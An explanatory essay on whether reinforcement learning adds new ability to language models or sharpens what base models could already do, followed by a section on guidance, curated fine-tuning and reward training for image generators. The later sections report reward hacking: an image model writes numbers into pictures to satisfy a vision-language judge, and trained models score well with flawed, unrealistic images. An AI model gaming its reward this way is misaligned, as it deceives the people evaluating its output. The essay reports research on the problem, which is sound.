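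To make this a decisive experiment, the developers would have to train a large model on old text by prediction alone, and then check that nothing later had slipped in. Talkie's output contains details about the Second World War and the United Nations, despite a filter meant to exclude them. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one suitable check, which is to ask a model about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and treat correct answers about events after its cutoff as signs of a leak. The developers would also have to run the main test on the base model, because the conversational version of talkie learned partly from the judgements of one Claude model and from chats with another, which could have introduced modern ideas.

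The test should use questions that nobody could answer at the cutoff but that people answered later, preferably with solutions that a program can check. It should score what the model writes, because a model that predicts a period's text well may still write poorly. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only on historical text were the best at giving high probability to period answers, but could not compete with commercial models when both had to write their own. The researchers should also fix the number of attempts in advance and report single attempts separately, since a program that picks the one correct answer out of thousands is partly responsible for the result.

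If the base model solved such problems at temperature 1, prediction alone would have surpassed its sources. If it succeeded only at low temperatures, the vote would explain part of the success. To measure what a reward adds, a copy of the model could be trained further with reinforcement learning on problems that people had solved by the cutoff. Failure by the base model would be harder to interpret, because the old text is in poor condition. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on raw machine transcriptions of old books gave only 30% of the performance that training on human transcriptions gave.

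## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or selects what was there

Researchers have run a simpler version of this comparison many times on current models, using problems whose answers can be checked. They test a base model, train a copy of it on such problems with reinforcement learning, and test the copy. The copy usually does much better on its first attempt. It is less clear whether it can solve problems that the base model could not, or only gives on its first attempt the answers that the base model would have reached after many tries.

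### Counting attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time will nearly always look unsolved after one attempt, but 256 attempts will produce a correct answer 92% of the time. Researchers therefore treat pass@k at a large k as an estimate of which problems a model can reach at all. To reduce noise, they draw n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random choice of k from the n would include a correct one:

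1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose that a test has two problems, and that training makes a model much better at one but removes its small chance of solving the other:

| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
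| Base | 20% | 2% | 11% | 62% | over 99% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better at k = 1, but the base models caught up and usually passed them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Tests on code and on mathematics with pictures gave similar curves.

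The trained models mostly solved problems that the original models could also solve. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Of about 50 programming problems, another original model solved 23, while its trained version solved 20, including one that the original had missed.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on 821 harder problems from a collection called Omni-MATH:

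| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain at k = 1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. The researchers compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and on MATH500 all six scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model at k = 256, so their claim that base models consistently come out ahead is too strong. The decline is clearer after longer training, when the Omni-MATH score had dropped by about five points, or about 43 problems.

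Part of the loss occurs because a trained model's attempts resemble one another more. But when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's, it improved only slightly at large k and still trailed the base model. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on written-out reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every k. This makes sense because a stronger model can supply solutions that the smaller one would never have sampled, while reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces itself.

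### Right answers by luck

With enough attempts, a model can guess the right answer to a problem it can't solve. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so picking one at random each time would give the right answer at least once in 256 attempts 23% of the time, and in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Guessing works even better on multiple-choice tests. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a base model scored 100% on MMLU-Pro with 256 attempts per question, but the test has at most ten options per question, so random guessing would score practically the same.

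To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 such problems, with at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25 such problems, with at least one valid solution for 23. For AIME, they first removed 12 problems that looked easy to guess. Among the remaining hard problems that they could judge, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six and the trained model for four of six.

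A solution counted as "valid" can still reach the right answer partly by luck. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct concerns a town of 900 people who own various items. After several failed attempts, the model found the right equation, but it added 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then calculated 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. Both totals were 100 too low, so the errors cancelled and the final answer of 73 was right.

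Luck matters much less for code, because a wrong program seldom passes a full set of unit tests. Since the curves cross on code too, guessing can't explain the whole pattern. But guessing does make small differences on AIME hard to interpret, because each problem is worth more than three percentage points.

### Sampling in place of training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes the base model's likely solutions more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve much the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with no training, answer key or reward. They aimed to sample from the power distribution, which raises the probability p(x) of every complete text x to a power α and rescales the results:

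π_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

They set α to 4, so a text that the base model finds twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

A low temperature, by contrast, sharpens the model's distribution one token at a time. If one text with probability 0.4 begins with token a, and three texts with probability 0.2 each begin with token b, a temperature of 0.5 favours b (0.6² = 0.36 against 0.4² = 0.16). Squaring the probabilities of whole texts favours a, which leads to the most likely text (0.4² = 0.16 against 3 × 0.2² = 0.12). Karan and Du argue that sharpening whole texts helps with reasoning, where a likely step can lead only to continuations that the model gives low probability.

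Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because the sum runs over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that needs only the ratio between two probabilities:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
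3. The program compares the old text x with the new text x′ and keeps the new one with the probability given below. Otherwise it goes back to the old one.
4. After about ten rounds of rewriting, the model adds another block and the program repeats the process. Rewrites can reach back to the beginning of the answer.

The probability of keeping the new text is

min{1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^α · q(x | x′)/q(x′ | x)}

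where q(x′ | x) is the probability that rewriting x would produce x′. The first ratio favours texts that the base model finds more likely. The second corrects for the fact that some rewrites come up more often than others.

Karan and Du compared this with GRPO training on mathematics problems. GPQA in the table below is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. All scores are for single answers.

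| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
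| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval. At larger k on MATH500, it also beat the trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it matched the base model at the largest k, so it improved the first answer without losing variety. However, generating an answer this way takes about nine times as many tokens.

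The comparison on code favours power sampling because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics. For Phi, that training lowered the HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so the 60-point gap between the two methods is partly due to a bad training run. Sampling at a low temperature also produces much of power sampling's improvement on its own. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it gave 19 of the 25 points that power sampling added.

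### Is the sharpened distribution the right target?

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (October 2026) argued that power sampling works by moving towards more probable text, rather than by sampling from the power distribution. They ran the Metropolis–Hastings sampler for 400 steps and found that at high α it accepted almost only rewrites to which the base model assigned a higher probability. Power-SMC, a later method built for the same distribution, had a similar fault, since most of its candidates descended from a few early ones.

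A much simpler search did nearly as well as Power-SMC. It generated 16 answers in parallel at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most likely under the base model and replaced the other 12 with copies of them. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, this scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

Talwar and colleagues tested the target itself by training models to match the power distribution. In reward training with a penalty, the optimum multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(reward/β). If the reward is β(α − 1) log π_ref(y), the multiplier equals π_ref(y)^(α−1), and the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^α, which is the power distribution. This reward measures only the model's own confidence and doesn't check whether the answer is right.

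The gains depended on the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA after the new training, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% for low-temperature sampling. For Phi, the training added two points on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into very short answers. Each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, which gives short texts an advantage, and raising probabilities to the fourth power makes that advantage far larger. The samplers had avoided this problem because they never got close to their target distribution.

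*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reported clearer gains from similar training in the same month. The model writes 16 candidate answers in blocks, and a frozen copy of the original model assigns them weights based on the power distribution. The model then trains on its own answers in proportion to those weights. A correction stops a candidate from gaining weight merely by finishing early. With both versions sampled at a temperature of 0.25, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 70.1% to 78.5% on MATH500 and from 76.1% to 91.1% on GSM8K. Two more training runs did slightly better on both tests. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain on MATH500 was only about three points at temperature 1, close to the margin of error.

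The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues estimated that a smaller model had absorbed sharpening with an exponent of about 2 at most, although the target was 4, so their models had moved towards the power distribution without reaching it. Talwar and colleagues also found that mild sharpening, with α at 1.5, raised pass@k at large k. Moderate sharpening seems to help models whose likely answers are usually right, as with chess models sampled at low temperature, but full sharpening can cause new problems.

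These results weaken the case that rewarding a model for correct answers must have taught it something. In a small comparison starting from the same Qwen3 base model, the sharpening method scored about four points higher than GRPO on MATH500 without using an answer key. Much of the evidence on both sides also comes from Qwen models, which may be unusual. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when the rewards were unrelated to correctness.

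### Training that seems to reach further

Other researchers report that reinforcement learning does let models solve new problems. Yao and colleagues describe a project called ProRL, whose developers blamed the narrowing on earlier runs that stopped after only a few hundred steps. The developers trained for longer, periodically resetting the reference model, and reported that their model found new kinds of solution.

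Yao and colleagues offer an explanation for why a model's range might shrink and then grow. On average, a training step changes the logit of answer v, the raw score behind its probability, by an amount that simplifies to

η · π(v) · [r(v) − r̄]

where η is the learning rate, π(v) is the answer's current probability, r(v) is its reward and r̄ is the average reward under the current model. An answer that the model rarely gives therefore changes slowly, however good it is. Suppose that a model knows a decent answer and a useless one, and very occasionally gives an excellent one:

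| Answer | Reward | Early probability | Early push | Later probability | Later push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 0.5 | 50% | +0.120 | 98% | 0 |
| Excellent | 1 | 1% | +0.007 | 1% | +0.005 |
| Useless | 0 | 49% | −0.127 | 1% | −0.005 |

The push is the change in the logit divided by η. Early in training, nearly all the increase goes to the decent answer. Once that answer dominates, the average reward is about 0.5 and the decent answer is no longer better than average, so only the excellent one still gains. If the run stops before then, the model's answers will be less varied and it will have learned nothing new.

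The account works only if the rare answer gets a higher reward than the common one. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, two correct answers to the same problem get the same reward, so the reward doesn't move the model from one to the other. Yao and colleagues suggest that other terms in the algorithm create small differences, but their example assumes larger ones. The rare answer must also still be possible after the first stage, and it may not be if the model almost never samples it.

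Their own experiment tried to keep output varied by training only on the below-average answers in each group, making those less likely. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 14 within 256 attempts before training, 14 after ordinary GRPO, and 20 after this variant. The gain is large for this measure, but the variant also made the model's output less predictable than the base model's. More varied output means more different guesses, and 256 random guesses would get nearly a quarter of AIME problems right. The researchers would need to read the reasoning behind the six extra answers to rule out lucky guesses.

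In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) invented four small algebraic systems to avoid problems familiar to the models. In one, each state consists of three letters, and combining two states adds the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting from A = 0 and wrapping round after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

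A task counted as out of reach if the model had failed all 128 attempts at it, and as learned if the trained model then solved it at least one time in eight. By this standard, the models learned 22.6% of the out-of-reach tasks, and after training they solved those about 60% of the time on average. Nobody had shown the models a chain during this training, so they must have combined what they had learned about single steps.

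Wang and colleagues explain the jump by multiplying the success rates of the steps. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes five steps 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. At 70% per step, the figure is 0.7⁵ = 17%. Training that only makes each step more reliable can therefore lead a model to regularly complete a task it had seemed unable to do.

In the same results, whether a model counts as "unable" depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 0.24% success rate fails all of 128 attempts about 73% of the time, but 1,024 attempts would include a success 92% of the time. Wang and colleagues would call the trained model's ability new, while Yue and colleagues, testing with more attempts, could describe the same change in probabilities by saying that the ability was there all along. Wang and colleagues also saw some of the narrowing, as Llama and Gemma models got worse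 at certain single operations they had previously done well.

Cai and colleagues used outside help to make the hardest problems useful for training. They sampled each training problem 256 times to measure how hard it was for the model. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond its limit, and continued training with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times.

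The new training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics tests, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Before the new training, the models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts, counting each model's failures separately. Afterwards, they solved 226 of these but failed 38 problems they had previously solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

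Reinforcement learning can't be credited with all of these gains, because the teacher's solutions brought in reasoning from outside the model. Cai and colleagues compared the full method with the base model and with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not with a model trained only on the teacher's solutions. Sixty examples is very little training data, so the reinforcement learning that followed probably mattered too.

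### Proofs that were in no training set

These experiments all used open models of modest size, on problems with known answers. In late 2026, much stronger systems began to solve famous problems that nobody had solved. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

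Some of the ideas behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a person, Levent Alpöge, who described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In October, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

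Moshkovitz's judgement is stronger evidence of novelty than any pass@k curve, because Moshkovitz knew what people had already tried. But the judgement was about the finished proof, not how the system found it. A construction can be new even if each step was familiar, just as Wang and colleagues' models solved new chains using operations they had practised one at a time.

The proofs show that an AI system's output can be better than anything in its training data. No training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one, so a system limited to the quality of its sources could not have helped to produce it.

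These results, like the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, don't show which factor was responsible. Claude was trained with prediction and reinforcement learning, but it also had an expert's guidance and a program that could check its work, and any of these might have been essential.

For a proof this long, it is also hard to say what it would mean for the base model to have had the ability already. If a proof takes 1,000 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete it about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 37% of the time. In one sense, training that raised the per-step accuracy from 90% to 99.9% would only have made likely steps likelier, but no one could have obtained the proof from the first model by sampling whole attempts. Yue and colleagues similarly note that, with an astronomically large number of samples, even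 random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution.

A proof checker changes this calculation without any training of the model. If a program could reject each wrong step as soon as it appeared, the model with 90% accuracy would need only about 1,111 tries to get through all 1,000 steps. Real proofs are harder because a checker such as Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof. An expert's guidance, or judgement learned through reinforcement learning, could matter most in choosing a promising direction.

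To separate these factors, researchers could give Claude's base model the same guidance, checker and amount of computing, and see how far it got on similar problems. They could also run the post-trained model without the mathematician. Both tests would need open problems that neither model had seen solved, which now rules out the Riemann hypothesis.

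## How image generators are made to produce better pictures

A diffusion model that matched its training data exactly would produce pictures as good, on average, as the training pictures, but plain sampling produces much worse ones. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) note in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that these pictures tend to be incoherent and unfaithful to the prompt, even when the model is large.

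In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the problem to the training loss, which pushes a network to cover all the data. A network of limited capacity then spreads its probability too widely. They trained a small network on points arranged in a branching shape, and many of the points it generated lay outside the shape. In an image generator, such outliers are broken pictures. One unguided sample, meant to show a castle, contained rough sketches of two or three castles in unrelated styles.

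Lowering the temperature improves the output of language models. The obvious equivalents for image generators are to add less random noise during sampling or to scale up the network's estimates, but both produce blurry pictures.

### Exaggerating the caption

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a method that does work. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted it, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). During training, a program deletes the caption from a random 10% or 20% of the examples, so one network learns to estimate the noise both with and without a caption. During generation, the network runs twice at each step and the program combines the two estimates:

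ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(x, c) − w · ε(x)

Here x is the noisy picture, c is the caption and w is the guidance strength. Setting w to 0 gives ordinary sampling.

In a picture captioned "a red fox", suppose one pixel has a noisy redness value of 0.5, at a stage where the noisy value is 0.8 times the clean value plus 0.6 times the noise. Without the caption, the network estimates the noise as 0.40, which implies a clean value of (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.40) / 0.8 = 0.325. With the caption, it estimates 0.30, which implies 0.40. With guidance at w = 3, the combined estimate is 4 × 0.30 − 3 × 0.40 = 0, which implies 0.625. The caption made the pixel slightly redder, and guidance made that change four times as large. If 1 is the brightest possible red, w = 9 would overshoot it. Ho and Salimans saw saturated colours in strongly guided pictures.

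They measured the effect using ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by subject. FID compares generated pictures with real ones, and a lower score is better. The Inception score rises when a standard classifier can identify with high confidence what each picture shows.

| Guidance strength w | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
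| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance brings the output closer to real photographs. More guidance makes each picture easier to recognise but reduces the variety across a batch. At a guidance weight of w = 4, the FID (lower is better) is about three times as high as with no guidance. Karras and colleagues note that people often use high settings anyway.

If the network's estimates were exact, the combined estimate would point towards pictures that are more probable under

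p(x | c) · p(c | x)^w

where p(c | x) is the probability that picture x has caption c. Suppose that half the pictures labelled "malamute" are clear portraits, which fit the label with 90% probability, and the other half show distant dogs in snow, which fit it with 30% probability. At w = 3, the formula makes portraits 27 times as common as distant dogs, so they are 96% of the output. Nothing in the formula measures beauty. It favours pictures that are typical of their caption, and those are often clear, well-framed ones.

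### Why guidance is not exactly sharpening

The formula describes a sharpened distribution, but Bradley and Nakkiran showed that guided samples do not come from it, contrary to a common assumption in explanations of guidance. Guidance applies the formula to noisy pictures at every noise level, and sharpening a noisy distribution gives a different result from sharpening the clean one and then adding noise.

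They worked out one case exactly, with single numbers in place of pictures. The numbers have a variance of 2 overall and a variance of 1 among those with the chosen caption. Their formulas give these variances for the output of a perfect network:

| Guidance strength w | Sharpened distribution | Guidance with a random sampler | Guidance with a deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
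| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.008 |

Guidance removes more variety than the formula implies, and with a deterministic sampler it removes nearly all variety. In a second example, the data formed two well-separated groups, so sharpening would have changed almost nothing. Guidance still shifted the samples. With real image models the two samplers seem to behave alike, and Bradley and Nakkiran leave open why.

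They also proved that, in the limit of very small steps, guidance with the random sampler instead alternates ordinary denoising with small random moves towards a sharpened version of the noisy distribution. When they added more of these moves to Stable Diffusion XL, it sometimes produced good pictures without guidance. Some of the incoherence in plain samples therefore probably comes from the sampling procedure rather than from what the network has learned.

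### Steering away from a worse model

Guidance improves image quality as well as the match with the caption. Karras and colleagues' explanation is that estimating noise is harder without a caption, so the network does it less accurately. One of their models had an FID of 2.56 when given the subject and 11.67 when not. Guidance moves the result away from the uncaptioned estimate, and so also away from that estimate's errors.

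To separate the two effects, they gave both networks the same label but made the second one smaller and trained it for a sixteenth as long. A weaker version of a model tends to make the same mistakes in the same places, only larger, so the difference between the two estimates indicates where the stronger model goes wrong. The FID improved from 2.56 to 1.34, compared with 2.23 for the best setting of ordinary guidance. Training the weaker model added only 3.6% to the training compute. The pictures also stayed more varied than with ordinary guidance, which turned an unusual palace into a rather idealised one.

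The researchers then checked the explanation by damaging a good model. They randomly switched off 5% of its units, a procedure called dropout, which worsened its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. Guiding this damaged model with a copy at 10% dropout, which scored 15.00 on its own, brought the FID back to 2.55. Guidance did not help when the two models had different kinds of damage.

Neither network received information about which pictures were good. A lower FID means a closer match to the training data, so this improvement comes from imitating that data more closely, and it happens entirely during sampling. Strong caption guidance instead moves the output away from the data, towards pictures that are more typical than real ones.

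Developers of large image generators seldom release a smaller, less trained version to use as the guide. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes using the same network as the guide, with dropout switched on, although Karras and colleagues had found that guides made by artificially degrading the main model did not work.

### Asking for the better pictures

Users can also ask for quality by adding tags such as "masterpiece" to a prompt. A tag works like any other part of a caption. Suppose one picture in ten is excellent, and people wrote "masterpiece" in the captions of 5% of the excellent pictures and 1% of the rest. If the rest of the prompt fits both kinds equally well, adding the word raises the share of excellent pictures from 10% to 36%. Guidance at w = 3, if it followed the formula exactly, would raise that share to 99%, so even a loosely applied tag can have a strong effect.

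A quality tag in a prompt reflects the judgement of whoever wrote the captions. It would also favour anything else associated with the word, such as the look of old oil paintings. A tag can only affect things that captions mention. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of file size, which a prompt cannot control because captions rarely state it.

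An aesthetic scorer rates every picture by the same standard. The best-known one, the LAION aesthetics predictor, was trained on 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. Most of the top-rated pictures were artworks, so its scores depend partly on the kind of picture and not only on its quality. Developers use such scores to discard unattractive pictures before training. Researchers have also used them to select prompts and generated pictures. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) tested two methods, searching for the prompt with the best score and generating 16 pictures to keep the highest-scoring one.

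### Two thousand chosen pictures

Meta took selection much further with its model Emu (Dai, Hou and colleagues, *Emu*, 2023). The team first trained the model on 1.1 billion captioned pictures. They then used automatic filters, including an aesthetic score and the number of likes, to reduce a separate pool of billions of pictures to 200,000. General annotators cut these to 20,000, and specialists who knew the principles of photography chose the final 2,000 for qualities such as composition, lighting and colour. The team wrote new captions for these 2,000 pictures and fine-tuned the model on them.

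Five annotators compared each pair of pictures without seeing the prompt. They found the fine-tuned model's picture more attractive 82.9% of the time on a standard set of 1,600 prompts, and 91.2% of the time on 2,100 prompts based on what real users ask for. The fine-tuned model also followed prompts better. On the users' prompts, annotators judged its picture closer to the prompt 47.9% of the time and the original model's 18.5% of the time, with ties in the rest. Dai and colleagues suspect that the handwritten captions helped.

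Very few pictures were enough. The researchers compared versions of the model with Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open model at the time:

| Pictures used in fine-tuning | Preferred to Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|
| None | 24.8% |
| 100 | 60.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 2,000 | 67.0% |

A model cannot learn from a hundred pictures how light falls on a face or a glass of juice. The researchers argue that the original model could already make attractive pictures and that fine-tuning restricted it to them. Both stages use likelihood training, and the improvement comes from changing what the model imitates. However, the researchers also raised a noise setting that increases contrast, from 0.02 late in the first stage to 0.1 in fine-tuning. This may account for some of the improvement between no fine-tuning and fine-tuning on 100 pictures.

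The team stopped fine-tuning after at most 15,000 updates of 64 pictures each, enough to show the model every picture 480 times, because longer training reduced the range of things it could draw. Objects that the model had not learned properly in the first stage could still come out badly after fine-tuning.

### Rewarding the finished picture

Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of each output according to its score, but for a diffusion model the probability of a whole picture is too hard to compute. Black and colleagues solved this by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. Each step samples a slightly cleaner picture from a normal distribution, whose simple formula makes the step's probability easy to compute. A program scores the finished picture, and training makes every step that led to a high-scoring picture more probable.

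"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" applied its method to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several rewards. Rewarding small files made the model remove backgrounds and smooth the rest of the picture. Rewarding a high LAION aesthetic score turned realistic animals into artistic drawings, unsurprisingly, since the scorer rated artworks highest. For a third reward, a vision-language model described each picture and a program compared the description with the prompt. After this training, pictures matched prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" much better, although the original model had never succeeded with that one. Training on that prompt alone would have given no successes to reinforce, so the model must have applied what it learned from easier prompts. It also improved on activities outside its training set, such as animals taking an exam.

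The same experiments showed over-optimisation. Rewarding large files eventually produced pure noise. When the prompts specified how many animals to show, the image generator learned to write the number in the picture, because the vision-language model would accept the text in place of the correct number of animals. One picture had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

### Counts, lettering and positions

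An image generator can produce a beautiful picture of five giraffes when the user asked for four. Guidance can help correct the count only to the extent that the network's estimate changes when "four" replaces "five" in the caption. An aesthetic score is little help because it would be about the same for equally attractive pictures of four and five giraffes.

A program can check many of these errors, however. GenEval is a test that uses an object detector to count the objects in a picture and to find their colours and positions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, turned such checks into rewards. For counts, the reward is

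1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

so three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75. For lettering, it is one minus the number of edits needed to correct the text, divided by the text's length. A sign that reads "OPEN DIALY" instead of "OPEN DAILY" needs two edits in ten characters and earns 0.8.

Liu and colleagues started with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model. Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, has become the dominant method for generating images. Its usual sampler always produces the same picture from the same prompt and starting noise, but reinforcement learning needs variation to learn from. Liu and colleagues therefore derived a sampler that adds randomness at each step while keeping the same distribution of pictures at every noise level. They then trained the model with GRPO, which compares several outputs for the same prompt. Training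 with 10 denoising steps instead of 40 was more than four times as fast and did not lower the final reward.

| GenEval category | Before training | After training | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 50% | 95% | 85% |
| Relative position | 24% | 99% | 75% |
| Right colour on each object | 52% | 86% | 61% |
| Overall | 63% | 95% | 84% |

Text accuracy, measured as the average lettering reward, rose from 59% to 92%. The final figure means that about 8% of the characters still needed correcting, not that 92% of signs were perfect.

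Some of the GenEval gain may be specific to the test, because the same detector supplied the reward and the final score, and the training prompts used the test's templates. Results on other tasks suggest that much of the gain is real. On a separate test with different objects and relationships, the score for positions in the picture plane rose from 0.29 to 0.54, though the counting score rose only from 0.59 to 0.68. The model had trained on groups of two to four objects. When asked for five or six, it drew the right number 48% of the time, up from 13%, so its counting improved beyond the range it had trained on, but it had not learned to count in general. These results are from 2025, so reward training can probably do at least this well now.

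In these experiments, gains in coherence come mainly from sampling, gains in attractiveness from training on a small set of chosen pictures, and gains in correct counts and lettering from training with a reward. No one can yet say exactly how much each method contributes to the quality of a finished picture, because the studies used different models and judges. The methods also depend on one another. When Black and colleagues trained without guidance, results deteriorated after the first round, so they built a guidance strength of w = 4 into the training. *Flow-GRPO* comes closest to a direct comparison, and there reinforcement learning outperformed supervised fine-tuning by a large margin on the same model.

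### Higher scores and worse pictures

Checkable rewards do not prevent over-optimisation either. When Liu and colleagues trained without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the GenEval score still reached 95%, but an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77, compared with 4.01 when the penalty was used. The reward was based on a detector that counts objects without assessing how they look, so it did not penalise the drop in image quality.

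Gao and colleagues found that, for language models, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. Liu and colleagues found that it did work better for image generators, since the penalised model eventually reached the same reward as the unpenalised one while producing better pictures.

They also trained the model using PickScore, a reward model that predicts which of two pictures people would prefer. Without the penalty, image quality held up but variety collapsed. Pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise led to nearly identical results. A reward model that scores one picture at a time cannot detect this, because variety can only be measured across a set of pictures.

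As of 2026, developers have many ways to train image models with rewards but no settled way to stop the models from earning high rewards with bad pictures. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rapidly growing family of methods that adapt GRPO to flow-matching models. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a wide range of rewards and found that models consistently learned to score well with unrealistic pictures full of visual flaws.

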